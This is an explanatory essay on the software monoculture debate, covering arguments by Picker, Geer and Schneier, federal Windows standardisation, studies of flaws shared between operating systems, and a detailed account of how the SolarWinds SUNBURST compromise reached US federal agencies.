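Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, explained in *Cyber Security* (Picker, 2004) that variety across a country does not necessarily leave it with a backup. He was not a disinterested party, since his first footnote acknowledges research support from Microsoft and Verizon through his law school's programme in law and economics, but his argument can be judged without relying on his word.

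Picker imagined that Chicago's law school used only Windows and Yale's only Macs. A Windows virus would stop work at Chicago. Yale would carry on, but it could not produce the papers that Chicago's professors would have written. Diversity protects a function only if someone else can perform it on a different system. If Stanford and Yale are good substitutes for each other, each can use a single system as long as they choose different ones. An institution with no substitute needs several systems inside it. The market does not make substitutes choose different systems, and a 50% cap on Windows would not either. A government could meet the cap by running its tax agency on Windows and its weather service on Linux, but a Windows virus would still stop tax collection because the weather service could not take over the work.

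Picker thought that isolation, which he called autarky, was a cheaper way to keep some computers working than using different operating systems. He compared ten connected computers running ten operating systems with ten isolated computers that all run Windows. A new operating system is very expensive to create, especially with all the applications people need, while another copy of Windows costs almost nothing to make. Because an infected disk can be wiped and reused, he reckoned that keeping isolated spares meant buying little more than some extra hard disks.

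The comparison favours isolation too much. Geer and colleagues did not ask anyone to invent ten operating systems, and Linux and the Mac already existed. Picker also counted the cost of the spare machines but not the loss of their connections. He recognised that loss elsewhere in the paper. Amazon could not escape online crime by taking its servers off the network, because its business depended on that network. But customers could buy their books elsewhere if Amazon were down for a month, whereas nobody could easily replace the electricity supply.

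He therefore recommended isolation mainly for critical infrastructure, where operators can afford separate communication lines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had rules for isolating safety computers or allowing them only to send data. Other industries were becoming less isolated. Utilities had begun to run control systems over the internet, and one had decided that the business value of linking its control centre to its corporate network was worth the risk.

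This narrows the disagreement considerably. Geer relied on diversity to stop cascades among millions of ordinary machines, which would lose most of their usefulness if isolated. Picker's alternative, isolation, competes directly with diversity only inside governments and critical industries, where Geer and colleagues had proposed their cap. Even there, an isolated computer still needs software and data from outside, and either could carry an attack in.

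Picker also checked the story of cotton and the boll weevil, which the critics had used as a warning. The insect spread across the American cotton belt between about 1892 and 1922. Over the same thirty years, the harvested area rose from 18.9 million to 31.4 million acres, and output rose from 6.7 million to 10.1 million bales. Cotton's share of all planted land was 10.57% in 1909 and 10.78% in 1933. Farmers as a group had kept growing cotton by switching to varieties that bloomed earlier and moving to drier land.

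Picker's figures also imply that the yield per acre was about 9% lower in 1922 than in 1892, so growing cotton on more land may have hidden some of the damage. Another speaker at the conference where he presented the paper objected that changing varieties is a form of diversity. Picker replied that the question is whether people need the alternatives beforehand or can develop them once a threat appears. Cotton farmers had decades to adapt while Slammer's victims had minutes, so his history undermines the critics' example without showing that computer users could also wait for a threat to appear.

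He also objected to the analogy because a farmer can insure against the weevil by planting some corn, but people who want cotton sheets have no use for corn. Customers might likewise keep buying Windows even if a law forced Microsoft to produce Office for Linux, since Office had long been available for the Mac and few had switched. The US government had already rejected such a requirement in its antitrust case against Microsoft because this would have gone far beyond the violations the courts had found.

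Picker was also sceptical of full liability for software makers. In his example, nine customers each value a program at $200 and have nothing to lose from hackers, while a tenth values it at $20 and would lose $50. If the maker has to cover that loss, the tenth customer buys the program anyway, and society is $30 worse off than if he had gone without. But liability also gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw, which in the example would cost $10. Picker objected that a fully liable maker might spend up to $50 on a repair worth only $20.

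He found no argument in the 2003 report for setting the cap at 50% or for believing that two or three operating systems would be enough.

### The George Mason simulation

Sean Gorman and colleagues at George Mason University tried to calculate how much diversity a network needs. Earlier simulations had usually treated every machine on a network as equally vulnerable to attack. Gorman's team instead modelled the network as a landscape of predators and prey, in which each type of vulnerable device was a separate species. They varied the mix of species and looked for the point at which an attack on one species made the whole network fail.

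A simpler case shows why there might be such a point. Suppose every machine has links to four others and a worm can infect only linked machines on the same platform. An infected machine caught the worm from one neighbour, so it can infect at most three others. If 30% of machines run the platform, each infected machine infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies away. At 40% it infects 1.2, and the outbreak can keep growing. The threshold is one third. With eleven links per machine it would be 10%, and for a worm that can contact any address on the internet, it is close to zero.

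The team's first simulations put the point of mass failure at 23% to 24% of nodes, but this result came from a flaw in the code. Gorman (2004), in *Re: Diversity as defense*, told a mailing list of network operators that if the result had been right, even healthy competition would have left the network exposed and action against Microsoft would have achieved little, because nobody could enforce a rule that kept every vendor below 23% of the market. He noted that Microsoft's servers had made up only 23% to 24% of those on the internet when Code Red attacked them.

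According to the internet research firm Netcraft, the team's later report put the threshold at about 43% in most networks. Correcting the program had changed the policy implications almost completely, which is a reason to be cautious about the new number too. The researchers said the model was still rudimentary, and they had yet to test it with real networks and market shares.

Windows ran on about 97% of desktops, far above the threshold, but the George Mason team did not consider this dominance a threat to national security. They defined such a threat as catastrophic failure of the network. Desktops are at its edges, so the core would keep running, "even if there is nobody left to send traffic". Microsoft had only 21% of the web server market. Cisco made 85% of routers, which are at the core, but the team judged that attacks on them were less likely to spread by themselves.

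Geer used the same threshold to support diversity. When asked about it at the debate, he put the danger point at 50%, or possibly 43%. When he cited the George Mason report in 2005, he did not mention its conclusion about Windows. The two positions are compatible if they concern different harms, since working routers do little to help a government whose desktops have all stopped. But 43% is the share at which the simulated network failed, not a safe limit for the desktops in an office, where the links between machines may be quite different.

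### Denying the danger and disputing the remedy

Avi Rubin, who moderated the USENIX debate, asked the audience to vote on two statements before and after it. Geer's was that monoculture is a danger to security, and Charney's was that the proposed remedy would do little to make anyone safer. The statements are compatible, and Felten raised his hand for both each time. Geer had a clear majority in both votes, though a smaller one in the second. The audience was full of Linux users, so the vote is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. Geer commented under Felten's post that Charney had in effect conceded the danger and turned the debate into one about alternatives.

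Charney, Aucsmith and Picker directed their main arguments at the cost and usefulness of diversity, although Charney also maintained that Windows machines differ from one another and that uniformity has little to do with espionage. Ranum denied the danger because he did not think a monoculture existed, and Gunderloy denied that uniformity explained the worms. The George Mason team rejected the danger only for Windows and the core of the network.

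A government that agreed with either Ranum or Picker could keep buying identical computers, but if it agreed with Picker, it would also have to decide which of its systems were essential to the country and disconnect them from the public network.

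## How governments standardised instead, and what research found about diversity

The federal government had committed one of its largest departments to Windows before the seven experts published their report. In July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security signed a five-year, $90 million agreement for Microsoft software on about 140,000 desktop computers, according to Government Executive's *Microsoft chosen as exclusive Homeland Security contractor* (2003). Geer's later figure of more than 200,000 desktops suggests the arrangement grew. The department had 180,000 employees and wanted them to share one email system. Its other reasons were mainly lower costs for installation, maintenance, licensing and training, according to CRN's *Microsoft And Dell Win $90M Homeland Security Contract*.

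A few weeks later, the Blaster and SoBig.F worms interrupted networks at Air Canada, the railway company CSX, and the Navy and Marine Corps. The CCIA, the trade group about to publish the experts' report, urged the department to reconsider. According to Carlson (2003), in *Worms Spur Call for Diversity*, a spokeswoman replied that the department still intended to run Microsoft technology on every workstation and server. A month later, Steven Cooper described a less uniform plan to Congress, saying the department would probably expand its use of Unix and Linux.

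The Army bought Microsoft software for nearly 500,000 computers in a six-year deal worth about $471 million. It expected to save $50 million to $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Gets Army Contract*, or roughly 10% to 18% of what it would otherwise have spent. This is one of the few estimates of the savings from standardising, but it covers only software purchases, not the staff needed to run a second system, which mattered more to some buyers. After the Slammer worm disrupted Continental Airlines, its head of information security considered moving some computers off Windows. He told eWeek (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that he decided against it because of the cost of specialists for each system.

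### One product and one configuration

The Air Force standardised settings as well as software. A computer's configuration determines, for example, which services it runs, what passwords it accepts and who may install programs on it. From 2004 the Air Force moved more than 525,000 desktops to three fixed configurations, according to Nextgov's *OMB to require standard Windows desktop configuration* (2007).

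The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) extended this approach to the whole government in March 2007. Its deputy director, Clay Johnson, ordered agencies that used Windows XP or planned to move to its successor, Vista, to adopt standard security settings by 1 February 2008. His order, *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems* (Johnson, 2007), called for "a very small number of secure configurations". Vista had just been released, so agencies could start with secure settings instead of correcting poor ones later. The settings became known as the Federal Desktop Core Configuration.

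The order applied only to machines that already ran Windows or were about to, so an agency could still buy Macs or Linux machines. Some readers thought it required Windows, and *On standard configurations*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, corrected them at the time. CERIAS supported the baseline because Windows had so many settings that people often chose weak ones. It credited the Air Force's configurations with reducing incidents but gave no figure. It opposed making everyone use the same operating system, partly because variety limits the damage from a deliberately planted vulnerability. It also wanted the settings to be a minimum, so that skilled administrators could choose stricter ones.

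Johnson claimed that the standard settings made information more secure, improved network performance and lowered costs, but his order contained no data to support these claims. A commentary in Nextgov's *Standardizing & Improving Security* (2008) questioned all three, predicting tiny gains in security and enormous costs that agencies had no funds to cover.

Standardising the configuration rather than the product preserved little variety in practice, because the largest departments had already chosen Windows. Under the baseline, federal agencies were also adopting much of the same security policy, which removed some of the differences between machines that Marcus Ranum had cited in 2003 to argue that Windows was not a monoculture.

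### The Air Force workshop

On 30 October 2007, at the request of the Air Force's information office, eighteen speakers met in Virginia to discuss what its uniform desktops meant for security. They included Stephanie Forrest, who had proposed artificial diversity ten years earlier, and experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), Microsoft, Google and IBM. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University wrote the report. (Schneider is not to be confused with Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report.)

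They concluded that the effect of uniformity depends on the kind of attack, and they classified attacks by who introduced the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the administrator or user who set up the system. A technology attack exploits a design or programming error by the software's builder. A trust attack exploits a mistake by the network's architect, who let one system trust another too much.

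Uniformity helps against configuration attacks because experts can prepare a single configuration very carefully. If administrators set up 100 machines separately and get each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%. If experts write one configuration for all of them and have the same 99% chance of getting it right, the chance that all 100 are right is also 99%. However, any mistake in the shared configuration affects every machine. Users can also undo the experts' work, since visiting a website may download software that changes the configuration.

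Technology attacks become more dangerous because every machine has the same programming errors. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to exploit these errors once configuration mistakes became rare. A foreign government has little reason to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works, so the attacks of 2007 were a poor guide to later ones.

Trust attacks are a problem with or without uniformity, but diversity can make them easier because it lets an attacker start with the weakest machine. The Air Force was exposed to this because it grouped its machines into enclaves, where they trusted each other more than machines outside. Birman and Schneider knew of no defence that could simply be added to an existing enclave. They recommended redesigning enclaves so that membership gave a machine fewer privileges.

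| Kind of attack | Who introduced the weakness | Effect of uniformity | Recommended defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Administrator or user | Helps | One configuration written by experts |
| Technology | Software builder | Harms | Artificial diversity and network monitoring |
| Trust | Network architect | Gives the attacker fewer kinds of machine to choose from | Less trust inside the enclave |

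Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops because configuration mistakes were believed to be the most common weakness. But the participants had no data to confirm this. They assumed that the NSA had such data, but its presentation to them was unclassified. If configuration mistakes were a minor problem, the Air Force would have accepted greater exposure to technology attacks for little benefit.

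The advice also depended on the Air Force moving quickly from XP to Vista, which had some artificial diversity, and pressing the makers of its applications to add more. Birman and Schneider saw a serious risk if it installed the uniform desktops and did nothing else. They also warned about the Air Force's plans to run many servers on shared machines. The software that keeps such servers apart is a shared component, and an attacker who compromises it controls every server on the machine.

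They were almost as worried about web standards. Webmail used standard technologies that let a message run programs and open files, which made email a kind of operating system. The report suggested that these standards might be a greater threat in the long run than the dominance of Windows, because they work on Windows, Linux and the Mac.

### How address-space randomisation works

The artificial diversity in Vista was address-space layout randomisation, which moves whole blocks of code and data to unpredictable places in memory. It extends the idea behind Forrest's random padding, which varied the distances within a program's memory.

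Without it, a given piece of Windows code sits at the same memory address on every computer with the same version. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on his own computer. He finds a program with a buffer overflow, looks up the address of some useful code, such as a function that starts other programs, and writes an input that makes the faulty program jump to that address. The same input then works on every other copy.

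With randomisation, the computer picks new positions when it loads the code. The attacker's input still overflows the buffer and the program still jumps to the old address, but that address now holds something else. The processor usually runs two to four meaningless instructions before the program crashes. The legitimate parts of the program still work because the computer gives them the new positions.

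This protection is only probabilistic, since an attacker can guess. Suppose the useful code can be in any of 256 positions. A worm that tried one guess on each of the Air Force's 525,000 desktops would break into about 2,050 of them and crash the attacked program on nearly all the others. That is far better than losing every machine, but 2,050 compromised machines are plenty for a trust attack, and half a million crashes could be a disaster in wartime. Birman and Schneider knew of no good way to deal with these outages.

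The code's positions in memory also have to stay secret. A crashed program may leave a record of its memory, and an attacker who reads it may learn where the code was. Randomisation also does not fix a badly designed interface, because every copy has to offer the same one. In 2007, Windows Vista randomised the operating system but not the applications that ran on it.

Geer was still delighted. He told eWeek that in under three years the idea had gone from something that could get a person fired to a Microsoft product plan. Microsoft had accepted the argument for diversity, but in a form that made it easier for customers to keep buying only Windows.

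### How many flaws operating systems share

The workshop found no principled way to measure diversity, but ecologists have one, which Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018) applied to computers in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*. The effective number of systems is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the market share of system *i*, so four equally common systems score 4. In June 2013 Windows had 91.51% of desktops, the Mac 7.20% and Linux 1.28%, which gives an effective number of 1.386. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers scored lower, at 1.269, because nearly all ran Linux.

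The desktop score rises to 3.971 if every version of Windows, the Mac and Linux counts as a separate system. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman thought the true figure was closer to the lower score, because successive versions share millions of lines of code. The true figure depends on how many flaws the versions share, which market shares don't measure.

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, counted the security flaws that affected more than one operating system. They used the flaws that the US government's National Vulnerability Database had recorded for eleven server operating systems between 1994 and 2011. After they discarded 293 entries that were vague, disputed or duplicated, 2,270 remained. They first counted every flaw in a full installation, then repeated the count for an isolated server, which had no extra applications and which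 attackers could reach only over the network.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared, full installation | Shared, isolated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 426 and 560 | 8 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 | 1 |
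| Red Hat and Windows 2008 | 444 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems from different families had very few flaws in common, while Windows 2008 shared 84% of its flaws with the version before it. Of the 55 possible pairs, 9 shared no flaws in a full installation and 18 shared none when set up as isolated servers. (The paper's text gives these figures as 11 and 21, which does not match its table.) Only one flaw on the isolated servers affected as many as six systems. It was in software for the internet protocol TCP, and attackers could use it to stop a machine from working.

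Garcia and colleagues were interested in services that run on several servers and compare the results, so that the uncompromised servers outvote a compromised one. Such a service usually needs four servers to keep working correctly when one is compromised. To test whether past flaws could guide the choice of operating systems, they picked four using only data from 2000 to 2009: OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. Over the next two years, two flaws affected more than one of the four, while Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 shared 229.

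These results partly answer Scott Charney's objection that one program could attack both Windows and Linux. An attacker could still write such a program, but would nearly always have to find a separate flaw in each system.

The counts could be wrong in either direction. Garcia and colleagues expected them, on average, to overstate the overlap, because they had combined all the releases of each system, and two particular releases may share far fewer flaws. But the study missed flaws recorded under the name of a shared component instead of an operating system. Researchers also examine popular systems more closely, so some shared flaws may have gone unnoticed in the less popular ones. Garcia and colleagues called their results only prima facie evidence. They also cited Damir Rajnovic's count of 2,356 flaws in all kinds of software, 21% of which affected more than one vendor. An office with two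 operating systems may still use the same browser or document reader on both.

### Simulated attacks on varied networks

Using varied software does not necessarily reduce the damage from an attack, even when the programs share few flaws. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated attacks on an organisation with 2,003 computers, made up of ten groups of 200 and three servers. Each ordinary computer ran a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. Every piece of software had a set chance of containing a flaw. The simulated attacker broke into some machines and used them to attack others, and the researchers averaged the damage over 100 runs.

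Whether diversity helped depended on the quality of the alternatives. In one experiment, the first operating system had a 20% chance of being flawed and the second a 40% chance. Moving about half the computers to the second system raised the proportion of compromised applications from 36.9% to 45.1%. When the researchers instead gave half the computers a browser less likely to be flawed than the original, the proportion fell from 40.8% to 38.9%.

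They also replaced each program with ten independently written versions, all as likely to be flawed as the original. Against an attacker who could exploit every flaw, the average damage hardly changed. But the damage now rose gradually as the attacker acquired more exploits (working attacks on particular flaws), whereas in the uniform network one new exploit could compromise a large share of the machines at once. This agrees with the ten-agency example, where using more products leaves the average loss unchanged but makes very bad years rarer.

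More versions did reduce the average damage when the attacker had too few exploits to use every flaw. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker two exploits for each program and set the chance of a flaw at 20% per version. With ten versions, two are flawed on average and the attacker can exploit both, so about 20% of the copies are exposed, the same average as with a single version. With 20 versions, four are flawed on average, but the attacker can still exploit only two, so 10% of the copies are exposed. With 100 versions, the figure is 2%. The simulation therefore showed no significant gain up to ten versions and a diminishing gain after about 60.

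No government is going to buy twenty independently written word processors, so on these assumptions ordinary competition between vendors would not reduce the average damage. But assuming two exploits per program is pessimistic. An attacker with only one would begin to do less damage on average after five versions, and finding exploits costs money. In another simulation, an attacker who wanted to compromise everything needed almost ten times as many exploits against ten versions as against one. However, independent programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake means the attacker needs one fewer exploit.

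All these figures depend on settings the researchers chose, because they had no data from real attacks. The simulations are better evidence for how quality and variety interact than for how large the effect would be in a real agency.

A network can also change its software during an attack. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, compared replacing software versions on a fixed schedule with replacing them after detecting an attack. Scheduled replacement helped only if it covered much of the network and happened very often, which took a lot of resources. Replacement after detection slowed the attacker more, but it works only if defenders notice the attack.

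### Schneier changes his mind

In 2006 Bruce Schneier told eWeek that the risk was greater than in 2003. By 2010 he thought the case against monoculture that he had helped to make had three flaws. Ranum and Microsoft had already raised two of them: computers differ from each other more than Irish potatoes did, and diversity is expensive. The third was that an organisation can afford only a little diversity. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, but a company might manage two operating systems, and Schneier wrote that "two is little better than one".

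Schneier compared two ways animals keep their species going. A lobster lays thousands of eggs and abandons them, and a few survive, while a bird lays a few and looks after them. He thought a society's computer systems were more like the bird's chicks, because losing most of them would be unacceptable. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but now thought protecting existing systems was more important than diversifying them.

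The claim about two systems is wrong if the aim is to avoid losing everything at once. In the ten-agency example, adding a second independent product cuts the chance of a total loss from 5% to 0.25%. It also removes half the variance in yearly losses, which is more than the next eight products would remove together. The comparison with potatoes is misleading here because most of the benefit comes from the first alternative.

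The benefit depends on the two products having different flaws. Suppose each still has a 5% chance of compromise, but 84% of successful attacks on one also work on the other, matching the share of Windows 2008's flaws also found in Windows 2003. The chance of losing both is then about 4.2%, so two products are little safer than one. If only 10% of attacks work on both, the chance is about 0.7%. Garcia's counts suggest that Windows and Linux overlap less than that, though a count of flaws is only a rough guide to how often attacks succeed.

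Schneier also argued that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so using two systems makes it less secure than using one. This is true inside the kind of enclave that worried Birman and Schneider, where compromising one machine gives an attacker access to the rest. If each product independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing everything there is 5% with one product and 9.75% with two. The argument does not apply to two agencies whose machines don't trust each other. If either agency can do the other's work, running different systems protects that work better than running the same one.

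## How the SolarWinds compromise reached federal agencies

The monoculture debate was mostly about operating systems and office software, but in 2020 attackers reached federal agencies through Orion, a program little known outside IT departments. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold it to organisations for monitoring and managing all their network equipment from one place. According to Krebs on Security (2020), about 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and it was common in the federal government.

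*Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, CISA's alert about the breach, explains that administrators commonly gave Orion sweeping privileges because it had to monitor many kinds of equipment. Anyone who controlled the Orion server could use the same privileges. Running several operating systems therefore gave an agency little protection, since it might manage its Windows and Linux machines through the same copy of Orion.

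### The entry into SolarWinds

SolarWinds could not establish exactly when or how the attackers first got into its network. Its first detailed account, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021), put the earliest known suspicious activity in September 2019. In May 2021, its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, revised the date to January 2019, as Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* reported. GAO, Congress's audit office, repeated his date in *Cybersecurity* (2022).

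SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely ways the attackers got in. They may have used a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee. SolarWinds ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. The attackers then used stolen credentials for at least nine months to study the company's email and software development systems. They read some employees' messages and moved files that the company believes contained source code.

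### How the tampered update got a genuine signature

Programmers write source code, and a build system turns it into the program that customers install. The attackers tampered with the build system and left the stored source code alone, so SolarWinds programmers who reread their own code would have found no sign of the tampering.

In October 2019 the attackers tested the method by adding trial code to an Orion release. From 20 February 2020 they inserted a working back door, which investigators named SUNBURST. SolarWinds hired the security firm CrowdStrike, whose report *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers used. The tool checked every second whether the build system was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the back door, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It made the swap only if the file was exactly the version the attackers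 expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led the developers to investigate.

SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual. A digital signature lets customers check that a file comes from the company and that nobody has changed it since signing. The tampered files passed both checks because the attackers had made their change before SolarWinds signed them. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public report on the back door, dates one of these signatures to 24 March 2020. Customers downloaded the updates from SolarWinds' website that spring.

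Opponents of diversification had recommended prompt patching in 2003, but Orion customers who promptly installed the update in the spring of 2020 also installed the back door. Customers who put off the update were safe from it. In 2004, Paul Strassmann had imagined a supply-chain compromise much like this one, although he expected the attacker to destroy software everywhere. The SolarWinds attackers wanted to stay hidden, as Scott Charney had said spies would.

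### How the attackers chose their targets

The back door did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then looked for security tools, switched some of them off, and postponed its work if it found certain others running. Its later messages imitated Orion's normal traffic.

The back door's first message was a request to look up an internet address. It contained an encoded form of the name of the customer's network, so the attackers could tell which organisation had sent it. Their reply could shut the back door down for good or direct it to a second server, from which they could send it commands. According to Palo Alto Networks, a security company, this was the stage at which the attackers chose some organisations for further intrusion. CISA therefore warned that the first message alone did not prove that the attackers had used the back door, and told investigators to look for contact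 with a second server.

The update reached thousands of networks with almost no extra effort from the attackers, but each further intrusion took work and added to the risk of discovery. The compromise was not a cascade failure, because one customer's Orion server did not infect another's.

Once inside a chosen network, the attackers used as little malware as possible. According to FireEye, they preferred to log in with legitimate credentials, connected from internet addresses in the victim's own country, and routinely removed their back doors once they had another way in. Palo Alto Networks had the tampered software on one of its servers, but its security product blocked an attempt to run another hacking tool there.

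### Forged identities and cloud email

Many organisations kept their email in Microsoft's cloud instead of on their own machines. To open such a mailbox, an employee usually signs in through the employer's identity server, which issues a signed token identifying them. The cloud service accepts any token with the right signature.

The attackers used their high-level privileges to obtain the certificate that signs these tokens. They could then forge a valid token for an employee who had never signed in, and use it to read that person's email. They also added their own credentials to existing applications in Microsoft 365 so they could keep collecting data. Under some licences, Microsoft 365 did not record this kind of access. CISA found that the attackers had targeted the mailboxes of IT and incident-response staff, the people most likely to be discussing a suspected break-in.

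This fits what the 2007 Air Force workshop called a trust attack. The email service worked as designed, but it relied on an identity server that the attackers could now impersonate. Repairing individual machines would probably not have removed the attackers, so CISA advised organisations with signs of forged tokens to treat their whole identity system as compromised.

Agencies thus shared both Orion, which gave the attackers a way into agency networks, and Microsoft's cloud, which held much of the information the attackers wanted.

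### Discovery and attribution

Nobody recognised the back door for about eight months after the first tampered updates. The government's EINSTEIN sensors checked traffic at the edges of agency networks for known signs of attack, and nobody had yet identified the signs of this one. The attackers also worked from servers inside the United States, where the intelligence agencies can see little of what happens on private networks. SolarWinds later found two customer support cases that may have been related to the back door. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but had not found the cause.

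FireEye, a large security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). It announced the breach on 8 December. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, an interview with Ramakrishna, says that FireEye found the tampered Orion updates while investigating the breach. FireEye told SolarWinds on 11 or 12 December (accounts differ by a day) and published its report on 13 December. CISA ordered civilian agencies to shut down the affected versions the same day. Microsoft and other companies then redirected the address that the back door contacted first, which disabled any copy that had not yet switched to a second server.

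Because every affected customer received essentially the same code, one customer's discovery of the back door was enough to warn the rest. If the attackers had put different back doors into ten products, finding one would not have revealed the other nine.

On 5 January 2021, federal agencies said that Russia was probably responsible (Vanian 2021, *FBI, CISA, and NSA*). CrowdStrike and SolarWinds had made no attribution of their own at that point. On 15 April, the US government attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye's successor company did not link the attackers to APT29, a hacking group it already tracked, until May 2022.

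### What the numbers count

SolarWinds estimated from its records that 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version of Orion. The press often gave this figure as the number of victims, but some of these customers never installed the software, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact the attackers. Ramakrishna told NPR, in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, that far fewer customers were affected.

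CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, and his colleague Eric Goldstein told Congress that an organisation was "exposed" if it received the malicious version, and "compromised" if the attackers then used the back door to move into its network (*Modernizing the Federal Civilian Approach to Cybersecurity*, 2021).

Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger said on 17 February 2021 that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and warned that investigators might find more (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). An earlier joint government statement, quoted by TechTarget, had put the number of agencies at "fewer than ten", and Wales still put it at nine in March.

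SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through SUNBURST. The company based this estimate on a sample of the back door's internet address lookups, and it had an interest in a low number.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 33,000 | Customers who used Orion |
| Up to 18,000 | Customers who downloaded an affected version |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers hacked through the back door, by SolarWinds' estimate |
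| 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | Organisations that officials had confirmed as compromised by February 2021 |

The last two rows differ slightly, since nine agencies and 100 companies make 109 victims, probably because the officials were counting victims of the whole campaign, including some the attackers had reached without Orion. By either count, the attackers went on to exploit well under 1% of the customers who had downloaded the back door.

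The share was small because of the attackers' choices as well as the customers' defences. Thousands of networks had an open back door for months, and attackers seeking disruption could have used many more of them. Neuberger gave this as a reason for treating the breach as more than a single case of espionage. Many of the companies were also technology firms whose products could give access to still more networks.

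### The agencies and what the attackers took

Neither Neuberger nor Wales named the nine agencies when they gave the number, but several departments acknowledged breaches themselves. In December 2020, the Commerce Department confirmed a breach at one of its bureaus, and the Treasury secretary acknowledged that the attackers had got into unclassified systems. The Energy Department said the malware had reached only its business networks. In January 2021, the Justice Department said the attackers might have accessed about 3% of its Microsoft 365 mailboxes. It added in July that they had broken into email accounts at 27 US attorneys' offices.

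The first news reports, summarised in Cybersecurity Help's *FireEye reveals global SolarWinds supply chain attack*, said that the attackers had been monitoring internal email at the Treasury and at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. *SolarWinds Orion Breach Hacking Incident Timeline and Updated Details* lists a *Wall Street Journal* report of a breach at the Labor Department's statistics arm; the labor secretary said no data had been lost there. In autumn 2021, unnamed people involved in the investigation told Reuters that the attackers had obtained information about counterintelligence investigations, sanctions on Russians and the response to Covid-19. ChannelE2E included the Reuters report in its timeline.

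Wales told the Senate that the attackers appeared to be mainly after sensitive but unclassified communications at many of the confirmed victims (Wales (2021), in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*). They stole thousands of officials' emails, according to Newshub's *SolarWinds hackers could have been halted by simple security measure* (2021). They also looked for ways to compromise other technology suppliers, and Microsoft disclosed that an intruder had viewed some of its source code.

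The total amount the attackers took is less certain. The Associated Press reported that they had "complete access" to files and email at the nine agencies (Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). Neuberger had said, more cautiously, that officials believed, based on the attackers' techniques, that any file or email on a compromised network was likely compromised too. This was a presumption about what the attackers could reach and did not establish what they copied. The documented harm was a loss of secrecy, but when a reporter asked whether the attackers had also deleted or altered data, Neuberger did not rule it out.

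### Victims without Orion

Calling the whole campaign "SolarWinds" overstates Orion's role. In January 2021 Wales told *The Wall Street Journal* that about 30% of the victims, in both government and the private sector, had no direct connection to the company (Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021)). A CISA spokesperson confirmed to SecurityWeek that this was true of "significant numbers" of victims in both groups. Some reports went further, such as Gizmodo's *30% of ‘SolarWinds’ Hacking Victims Did Not Actually Use SolarWinds Software*, which said that these victims had no connection at all. Wales's wording allows for an indirect connection, for instance through a supplier that used Orion.

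According to CISA's alert, the attackers also got in by guessing passwords, trying common passwords on many accounts, and using administrators' credentials that organisations had not properly protected. In one intrusion that the security firm Volexity attributed to the same group, they used a stolen secret key to get past the second step of an email login. Wales also told the Senate that the attackers had broken into some victims' Microsoft 365 accounts before SolarWinds delivered the back door, and that investigators did not yet know how.

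If 30% of the 109 confirmed victims had no link to SolarWinds, the attackers would have reached about 76 through Orion, which fits the company's estimate of fewer than 100. But Wales gave his percentage nearly three weeks before Neuberger gave her totals, and the two officials may not have been counting the same victims. His figure also does not show how many of the nine federal agencies the attackers entered some other way.

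These victims matter for the monoculture argument because the attackers got into their systems without a tampered update, so replacing Orion with several competing products would not have protected them. Using several products would have made the other victims harder to attack, since the attackers would have had to tamper with more vendors' updates.

### Networks that blocked Orion's outgoing connections

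The attackers could not use the back door unless it could contact them. Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether victims could have neutralised it with a firewall that blocked the Orion server's outgoing internet connections. In its reply of 3 June, CISA (2021) agreed that blocking all such connections would have worked. It had seen networks where a firewall configured this way blocked the back door's attempts to connect, and those networks suffered no further intrusion.

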